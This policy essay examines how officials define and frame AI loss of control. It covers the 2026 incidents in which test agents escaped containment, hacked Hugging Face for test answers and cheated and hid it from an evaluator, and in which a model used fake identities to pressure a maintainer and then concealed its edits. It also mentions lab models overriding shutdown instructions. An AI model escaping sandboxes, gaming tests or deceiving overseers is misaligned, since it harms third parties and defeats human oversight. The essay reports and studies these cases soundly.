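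The release shifts responsibility away from companies, though perhaps not deliberately. The letter describes something companies are doing, which a reader can easily imagine asking them to stop. In Burnham's quotation, AI "advances" and systems "build themselves", as if no one were making this happen.

Burnham also described recursive self-improvement as systems building themselves without human *control*, whereas the institute defines it as AI research that needs no human *intervention*. A factory in which robots do all the work needs no human intervention, but the owner can still turn off the electricity. People might likewise achieve recursive self-improvement as the institute defines it and keep control of it, but under Burnham's description they would have lost control already. His description makes the technology sound more dangerous and obscures the most important practical question,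 which is whether anyone could still stop the process.

The phrase "tipping point" may also mislead. It suggests a moment that people would recognise, whereas the directors feared that the moment might pass before anyone had clear evidence of it.

In one respect, however, the release is more reassuring than the letter. The directors told the prime minister that they had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. The release omits this and proposes an agreement under which "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in", so readers might reasonably assume that somebody already knows how to do this.

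The Straits Times reports that Burnham read the directors' conclusion aloud to the parliamentary committee, including the words "highly uncertain". He added that it was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist. MPs heard a more careful account than people who read only the press release. Anyone who opened the letter could also see the hedge, and Self quoted it in his report that afternoon. Its omission from the press release probably mattered most to people who saw only a headline or a short clip.

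Burnham also told MPs about a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. He added that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These are urgent problems, but nothing he said about them suggested that an AI system had escaped anyone's control. If criminals used AI tools to attack the department, the tools did what the criminals wanted. The attack is therefore better seen as evidence of misuse than as an early sign of the "tipping point".

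### The proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to conclude his proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He proposed four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
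- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first guardrail addresses misaligned systems and the last mainly addresses misuse. Disclosure and independent checks could help with both, and might give governments earlier warning of recursive self-improvement. Burnham presented self-improving AI as the main danger, but none of the four guardrails would limit it. A company could automate all of its research, report this promptly and let experts inspect it, and still comply.

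In September 2026, heads of state issued a joint statement called "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. Burnham's milder version may be easier for the G20 to accept, particularly for members whose companies are competing to build the best models.

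The guardrails would do even less to stop people from gradually handing over decisions. The electricity company's AI system could do exactly what its owners wanted, with experts checking it every year, while the last people who knew how to run the grid retired. The release does not define "control", so it is unclear whether this would break the core principle.

The timetable is also a problem. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Before the G20's meeting in Miami, the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. The press release mentions no penalty for a country or company that ignores them.

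### Three hard cases

Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control comes in degrees. A *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, though doing so may take extensive resources. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and their example is human extinction. They say the boundaries are not exact.

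To place real examples on this scale, they reviewed 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They used that estimate for both severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). They set the boundary between Deviation and Bounded at about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 American risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion.

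Their scores run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each tenfold increase in damage adds about seven points. The $1.4 billion boundary falls at 62 points, and 100 points corresponds to $550 trillion. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would do $30 billion of damage, so none is a Deviation.

Here are three invented cases. In the first, an agent meant only to read a company's customer records deletes them, and an engineer stops it within an hour. In the second, an electricity company's AI system starts cutting power to some towns more often than the company's managers would like. They can switch it off, but that would leave the whole region without power for weeks, so they put up with it. In the third, a model copies itself without permission onto computers in a dozen countries, and nobody can find all the copies.

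| Definition or scale | Agent stopped within an hour | System too costly to switch off | Copies beyond reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK paper, 2023 (catastrophic loss of control) | No | Possibly | Only if they gain control of something important, such as financial systems |
| Executive Order 14110 (control clause) | Only if the model could evade people by deception or concealment | No, unless it deceives its managers | Yes, if it hid what it was doing |
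| EU Code of Practice | Yes, on the wording | Arguable | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | Yes, if it breaks its operators' rules | Yes |
| Apollo's degrees | Usually Deviation | Bounded, if the damage is great enough | Depends on the damage |

The table omits China's principle and Burnham's because neither includes a test. If "always" in Burnham's principle is taken literally, even the deleted records would breach it, which would make the principle almost impossible to follow.

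The agent that somebody stops within an hour fits the words of the EU definition, since the company could not reliably direct it. But the code concerns systemic risks, a term the AI Act reserves for large-scale ones. A regulator who treated every deleted database as a loss of control would soon have too many cases to notice a serious one. Stix and colleagues worry that such false alarms might lead people to dismiss the whole subject as speculative. Their own boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is also unclear. If the agent deleted a bank's payment records and caused $2 billion of damage before the engineer stopped it, the event would be easy to contain, like a Deviation, but expensive enough to be Bounded.

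In the electricity example, it is unclear whether the managers have kept the "ability" to shut the system down. A lawyer could say they have, because their switch works, while an engineer could say that an ability they could never use is not an ability. The International AI Safety Report's wording raises the same problem, because there is a clear path to regaining control, but taking it would mean weeks without electricity. "Bounded" describes this case well, provided that the power cuts do enough damage. But Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain. If the system ran the grid smoothly for decades while people forgot how to run it themselves, their scale would not register any loss of control.

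Most of the definitions cover a model that copies itself, which is probably what many people imagine when they hear that AI might escape. The wording still matters, because a company can lose the ability to shut a model down while humans in general keep it. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies that other people download, but each of those people can still shut down their own copy. Unauthorised copies that a model makes of itself are different because there may be nobody who knows where they are.

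They are also the hardest case for Apollo's scale. Stix and colleagues used one estimate of damage for both severity and persistence, so every scenario gets the same score on both. They acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent. Their graph has no place for a copy that sat idle on a forgotten server, which would be extremely hard to stop but would have done no harm yet.

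## What officials say the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers to look for the answers to their test. Until then, officials who warned about loss of control had relied mostly on laboratory experiments and imagined cases. They could now cite a real break-in, though it might be evidence of dangerous AI, a careless company, or both.

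### The break-in and similar cases

OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped, moved through OpenAI's own systems and went online, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a think-tank memo. They inferred that the test answers were on Hugging Face's servers and attacked those servers between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) made the incident public on 21 July. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's later technical report. The known damage was small. Scientific American reported that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and a limited set of internal data.

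Other cases soon came to light. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported a similar case at Google in September.

On 28 July the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents it was testing had been acting against real people, in some cases for days. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The model created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

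The agents reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions. Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, and it stresses that they did not escape.

Some official summaries omit these differences. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor whose summaries are partly AI-generated. Its entry *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) states that models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all "autonomously escaped controlled environments", but Anthropic says its models were already online. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views.

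### What an incident can prove

One incident is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and AISI drew roughly that conclusion from its own incident, describing the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new".

An incident is much weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Yet when Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which it thought Claude could have got online, it found only three incidents. The gap is very large, although the figures are not strictly comparable, since one incident may span several runs and Anthropic later found that its search had missed some records. AISI had repeatedly set one hard challenge with internet access, and neither figure measures how often AI agents attack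 strangers in general.

The fact that people stopped the agents in time doesn't prove much either. AISI admits that several cases were close and depended on someone being vigilant. A more persuasive agent might have got its code approved.

Officials also depend on other people's investigations. The UN's scientific panel based its account of the Hugging Face break-in on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR had agreed to answer a specific set of questions, not to look for every root cause.

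### Two explanations

The UN panel's press release of 21 September gives two explanations for the Hugging Face break-in. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that current training can give agents "goals of their own" and lead them to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The security explanation assumes that a skilled hacking agent given a hard problem can be expected to try every route it can find, and that ordinary precautions would have blocked those routes. If both assumptions are true, officials can learn what they need from OpenAI's defences, without knowing what the agents were trying to do. The remedy is then to restrict agents' access, monitor them as they work and perhaps make companies pay for the damage.

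AISI's report on its own incident supports much of this. The institute had relied on general security monitoring and had no system for watching the test as it ran. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and a mistake in some task instructions led them to believe they could succeed only by going beyond their remit. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

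The misalignment explanation needs more assumptions. It assumes that the agents did things they had been told not to do, or could tell people would forbid. It also assumes that this tendency comes from training and so will appear in other settings. Finally, it assumes that more capable agents are better at getting past safeguards, because otherwise good enough safeguards would solve the problem permanently. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to change how companies train models and to check what training has produced before giving a model more freedom.

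The UN panel's brief explains how training could have this effect. A developer scores an agent's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the agent cheats in a way the scorer misses, the same process makes cheating more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the scoring itself. Confining the agent more securely would not remove either tendency.

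The press release's phrase "goals of their own" goes further than most of the evidence supports. OpenAI's agents sought the answers to a test that OpenAI had set. AISI also concluded that its agents had acted "to complete the task" they had been given. Similarly, an employee who bribes an inspector to get a building finished on time may be breaking his employer's rules, but he is serving his employer's purpose. The agents' behavior is still misalignment, since the developers did not intend their models to put a high score above the rules. But it is different from an AI system pursuing a private project, which is probably what many readers of the press release pictured.

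### Evidence for and against

The two explanations are compatible, since an incident can result from both weak security and a model's tendency to exploit it. But officials with limited time and money need to know how much each contributed. AISI's incident offers some evidence because several models faced the same challenge under the same weak security.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
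|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

If poor security were the whole explanation, the models would probably have behaved more alike. However, the other models may have been less skilled or persistent rather than better behaved. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

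Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that OpenAI's system "did exactly what it was built to do". They write that harmful shortcuts become the logical route if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and enforces the rules weakly. The AISI runs with faulty instructions fit this explanation. A better test is whether agents misbehave when they have a legitimate way to succeed. AISI found that in some other runs an agent took unsanctioned actions even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. This counts against their explanation, although the evidence comes from a different incident and mostly from a different company's model.

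It also matters whether the agents knew that their targets were real, because a model that attacks a company it believes is simulated is doing the task it was given. AISI could not tell from the original records when Mythos 5 had understood that its actions were real, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

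This is the strongest published evidence for the misalignment explanation, but the targets in the rebuilt test really were simulated, so the model had reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. A model's answer to a direct question may also differ from whatever guided it while it worked. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Their advice seems sensible, because a model that can always find an excuse to think its targets are simulated is dangerous when they are real. Similarly, Anthropic judged the behaviour in its own four cases misaligned because its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

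An agent's concealment is hard to interpret. When someone publicly challenged the code that Mythos 5 had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But AISI had asked it to act as a hacker, and hackers hide from defenders, so the concealment may have been part of the role. OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, which was not part of any hacking exercise. Poor network security may explain why they got out, but not why they cheated or tried to hide it.

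Future tests could settle more of this if testers counted attempted break-ins as well as successful ones. Suppose AISI's new controls stop every attack. If agents with clear instructions and solvable tasks no longer try to reach outsiders, the faulty set-up was probably the main cause. If they keep trying, the controls have improved security without improving the agents' behaviour. AISI (2026) is investigating both causes. It wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether" models behave as expected, and that alignment failures had also contributed to its incident.

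### The UN panel's reports

Shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes the report's warning that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The report's examples included AI systems that overrode their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but only in laboratories.

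*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief of 21 September, is about a case outside the laboratory. The panel says people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" it. By that definition, control was arguably lost in the break-in, at least for a few days. OpenAI could hardly constrain agents whose escape it had not noticed, although Hugging Face did manage to stop them. The panel more cautiously calls the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one route to loss of control, which does not necessarily mean that control was lost.

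Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long feared a loss of control if an AI system had a misaligned goal, was capable enough to pursue it, and operated in an environment that let it do so. He said all three conditions had occurred together that summer in a real system.

Both explanations fit this list, since misalignment supplies the goal and poor security supplies the environment. A secure environment can limit what even a highly skilled agent with bad aims can do, but whether it blocks the agent depends partly on the agent's capability. A network that contains this year's model may not contain next year's. The panel therefore leaves open whether today's safeguards will work "once agents can understand them and plan around them". Bengio did not claim that all three conditions were necessary, and Stix and colleagues had argued that an ordinary malfunction could cause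 a loss of control without any misaligned goal.

According to the brief, between May and July the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and compromised parts of two companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. The panel then examines, as a separate question, how the same mechanisms could lead to worse outcomes in more capable agents. This projection assumes that the mechanisms will persist as the models improve and developers change their training. The break-in alone can't show that they will, so the panel also drew on wider research.

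It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and does not predict that one will happen. It also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. These positions are consistent, because being unable to predict a loss of control is not a reason to rule one out.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel only appears neutral, because mentioning extinction still serves to justify concern. They argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour would give governments enough reason to act without any contested claims about catastrophe. This is persuasive for harm on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, but less so for a disaster, because no company could pay for the damage. The brief itself notes that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover, and that courts might struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable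 care.

Tucker and colleagues also dislike the brief's vocabulary. A note in the brief says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and "do not imply humanlike minds". But the brief also says that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues are right to complain about "willingly", which is hard to read as shorthand for anything observable. They are less convincing when they say that such language shifts the blame from companies to models, because the same note attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". OpenAI trained the agents, so it would be responsible for any habits that bad training produced.

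Salvaggio (2026) had raised a similar complaint about the July report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, though he found its statement that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions" sensible.

The panel makes no recommendations because its mandate is to inform governments without prescribing policy. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger and offers these methods as options. It also observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good reason to share incident reports.

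### Bengio at the Security Council

Two days after the brief came out, its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, addressed the UN Security Council, speaking for himself. His speech, which he published on his website as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, is much blunter than the brief. He said AI agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways" and had done things that would be crimes if a human did them.

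"The dangers are real and imminent," he told the council, although the panel had declined to estimate when a severe loss of control might happen. He may have meant only that agents were already launching cyberattacks, and he conceded that the future "remains uncertain and debated". But he had just spoken of an "unprecedented threat", so many listeners would have thought he meant a more serious danger than stolen credentials.

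He also left out the more ordinary explanation, neglected cybersecurity, which his panel had called the "immediate lesson" of the break-in. He told delegates that agents had "escaped their individual containment", but not how good the containment was.

But Bengio went further than the brief on responsibility. He accused a handful of companies and countries of "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate" and rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. He wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of sidelining corporate liability, but Bengio, its co-chair, had asked the Security Council for it two weeks earlier.

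Not all of the proposals are based on the break-in. Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. The break-in is most relevant to loss of control. It also shows that AI agents can hack, which matters for misuse, but it has little to do with concentration of power.

### Britain's technical response

Three weeks later, on 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described the problem much more calmly. The institute wrote that progress in AI had "outpaced several practices" for managing risk, and that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

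Governments set up safety institutes largely to test models before the public could use them. OpenAI's prototype was never going to be released to the public, so a check just before release would have come too late or not happened at all. Bengio also concluded that checks should come earlier when he asked developers to prove that systems were safe to train.

They disagree about what to do. AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with companies on good practice that might later inform formal standards. The institute depends on companies for access to their models, which may explain this approach. Its staff may be no less worried than Bengio, as the following month its directors sent the prime minister their warning about current safety techniques.

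### American and Chinese descriptions

Two members of the US Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, cited the break-in within two days of OpenAI's announcement. They introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require some developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The bill addresses the word "stop" in the UN panel's definition, but a switch would not have helped OpenAI during the days when it didn't know its agents had escaped. Alabama opened an investigation, according to the OECD's monitor.

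Chinese state media reported the UN panel's findings without comment. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) repeats both of the panel's explanations and describes OpenAI and Hugging Face as American companies. It takes its headline from the most alarming line in the press release and omits the statement that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control. Xinhua wrote the article in English for readers abroad, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese officials thought of the break-in or told people in China.

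## Safety, security and competition

Officials who agree that AI could be dangerous often disagree about where the danger comes from. In a *safety* frame, the threat is the AI system itself, which may fail or do things nobody wanted. In a *security* frame, the threat is people who might use or steal the system, such as terrorists, criminals and hostile governments. In a *competition* frame, the threat is that another country will have better AI first.

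| | Safety | Security | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is the threat | The AI system, or a developer who releases it too soon | Hostile states, terrorists and criminals | Rival countries, and regulators at home who slow the industry down |
| Who protects the public | Developers, independent testers and regulators | Police, intelligence agencies and companies' security staff | AI companies, with help from the government |
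| Typical policies | Tests before release, alignment research, licences, pauses | Guarding models against theft, export controls, prosecutions | Fewer rules, more data centres, selling the country's AI abroad |

Burnham's warning about self-improving AI was mainly about safety, and Kendall and Jarvis's letter to business leaders was about security. President Trump framed AI as a competition in September 2026, when he said that the race with China would have a winner and a loser and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

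A company can solve one of these problems and still have another. A model that always does exactly what its user asks solves much of the safety problem, but it would also obey a criminal who stole it. A well-guarded data centre keeps thieves away from a badly trained model, but the company's own staff may still lose control of it.

Safety and competition conflict more directly, because those who emphasize one can present the other side's remedy as a cause of danger. British officials warned in 2023 that rivalry between developers might lead to a "race to the bottom" on safety. The Trump administration warns that heavy regulation might cause America to lose the AI race.

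### Four summits

The first international AI summit had "safety" in its title, but the next three did not. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In May 2024, South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit, where leaders put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

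About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They wanted to widen access to the technology, prevent a few companies from dominating the market and limit the environmental cost. They also wanted AI to be safe, as well as open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, secure and trustworthy. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risk they promised in that passage to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity" from false or misleading content. They did not mention biological weapons or models that evade human oversight, both of which ministers had described in Seoul nine months earlier.

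The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. A British government spokesperson said that it did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". By contrast, the American vice-president, JD Vance, called in his Paris speech for less attention to AI's dangers in general.

Both countries did endorse the New Delhi declaration in 2026, as did China and more than 80 other countries and international organisations. Its seven themes include access to computing power, economic growth, scientific research, and secure and trusted AI. Under the last of these, the signatories recognised the value of voluntary measures by industry.

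The summits' names are weak evidence of what governments feared, because the host chooses the name and other governments may attend for reasons that have little to do with it. The summit statements are better evidence, and they show safety losing its central place between 2023 and early 2026. The main worry in Paris and New Delhi was that poorer countries and ordinary workers would miss out on the benefits of AI. That concern doesn't fit under safety, security or competition, so competition did not simply replace safety.

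### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as power plants and chip factories.

Vance's speech performs all four of Entman's functions. He described the problem as heavy regulation that could kill a new industry, and he blamed governments that regulate too early, with Europe's as his main example. He expressed his judgement with the term "hand-wringing", and his remedy was to build and deregulate. He also suggested that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules because the rules would hurt their smaller competitors. He did not name a catastrophe that AI might cause, though he said that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window".

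He also presented AI as a security issue. He warned other governments that authoritarian states had used AI for surveillance and censorship, and that buying technology from them could give those states access to a country's information infrastructure. His remedy was for allies to buy American AI instead. Security and competition arguments are easy to combine when the enemy and the commercial rival are the same country.

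### The British institute after 2025

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle announced at a security conference in Munich that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," but added that a renewed focus would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them.

Some of the institute's work did change. It set up a team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study how criminals use AI. The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak's government had promised when it launched the institute in November 2023 that it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

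Its work on misalignment, however, grew. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December covered models' ability to copy themselves. In 2026 its researchers investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked strangers, and its directors warned the prime minister about AI that improves itself. Kyle was therefore largely right about the institute's research on loss of control, but the new name, which suggests an office that works on hackers and terrorists, describes that research less well than the old one did.

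The institute's dependence on companies' goodwill for early access to their models constrains it more than its name does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share them. In September 2026, the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. For 17 days, British testers lost access to models they were supposed to check before public release, and the decision had nothing to do with their findings.

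### The American institute's three names

The American counterpart began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said standards would no longer limit innovators.

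The centre kept some of its old work. It remained the companies' main contact in the government for voluntary testing, and it still looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. But Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. One of its best-known publications under the new name, an autumn 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also served as an argument for buying American AI. The centre reported that the Chinese models performed worse than American ones, were easier to hijack and repeated more of the Chinese Communist Party's claims.

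Some of the change came before the institute was renamed. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had given the institute's outside research partners new instructions. These dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted and asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

In autumn 2026 the centre was given a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That November, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director appointed in April had lost the job within days, and the next had resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

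Burke also reported, citing two former officials who would not give their names, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The former officials did not allege that anyone had altered a finding, but outsiders could not easily check because the centre was not releasing reports.

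The centre's third name cannot have caused most of these problems. In August, a month before Trump ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence", members of Congress were already asking why the reports had stopped. The 2025 renaming came with new tasks, while the known changes in 2026 concern who leads the centre, whom it answers to and what it publishes.

### America's AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan compared AI to the space race and argued that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It recommended removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies, and exporting American chips, models and software to allies. It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change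 from its guidance on managing AI risk.

In the plan, the White House warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it asked the renamed centre to test for them. It recommended tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA to stop terrorists from buying the parts of a pathogen. It also wanted federal agencies to prepare for incidents involving AI.

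Another section proposes research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems. In it, the White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The AI Security Institute's directors would have seen this as a reason to doubt that people could control much more capable systems. The White House concluded instead that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

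The British and US governments therefore use the same fact to argue for different things, safety in Britain and competition in the US. The US plan treats ignorance about AI as an obstacle to adopting it, which research can remove. The difference in motive might not matter much in practice, since the research would be useful whoever paid for it and why, but it matters more when the research goes badly. An official who wants to control AI in order to use it in weapons may accept a system that is reliable enough to be worth using, whereas an official who fears losing control permanently would want a stricter standard.

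### "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would call AI "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, writes that Trump promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. Trump then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that "super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September, Trump signed an order for US agencies to use the term.

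Executive Order 14434 directs federal departments and agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. An alert by the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), explains that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are. The order also gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress.

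Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order applies the existing legal definition of AI to "Super Intelligence" until Congress adopts a new one. That definition covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. The American government's use of "Super Intelligence" therefore now includes email spam filters and programs that suggest films.

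The administration's reason for the change has some merit. "Artificial" can suggest a poor imitation, as in artificial flowers, and the computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term in 1955, long before machines could do much. The White House argued that the most advanced models no longer just copy human thinking or take over parts of it, and that the new name better captures their "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House's reasons at length. The argument would be reasonable if the order covered only frontier systems, but it doesn't suit the spam filters that the order also covers.

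The larger objection is that researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI that is better than the best human minds at nearly everything. Sunak used it in 2023 for the technology that humanity might lose control of. In the safety frame, the word refers to the most dangerous kind of AI, but Trump's order applies it to all AI, as praise. Officials who want to warn about the dangerous kind now need another word. When a senator such as Bernie Sanders calls for a ban on superintelligence, a reader who follows federal usage could think that he wants to ban all AI.

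Ted Lieu, the Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, promised that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government did. Federal agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. Giella found a State Department page that calls a project its main effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

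Trump has said that people who still use the old term are "the enemy". In early December he also expressed some doubt about the new one, saying that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### The September accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed an agreement with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies each promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes him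 calling it "almost like a constitution".

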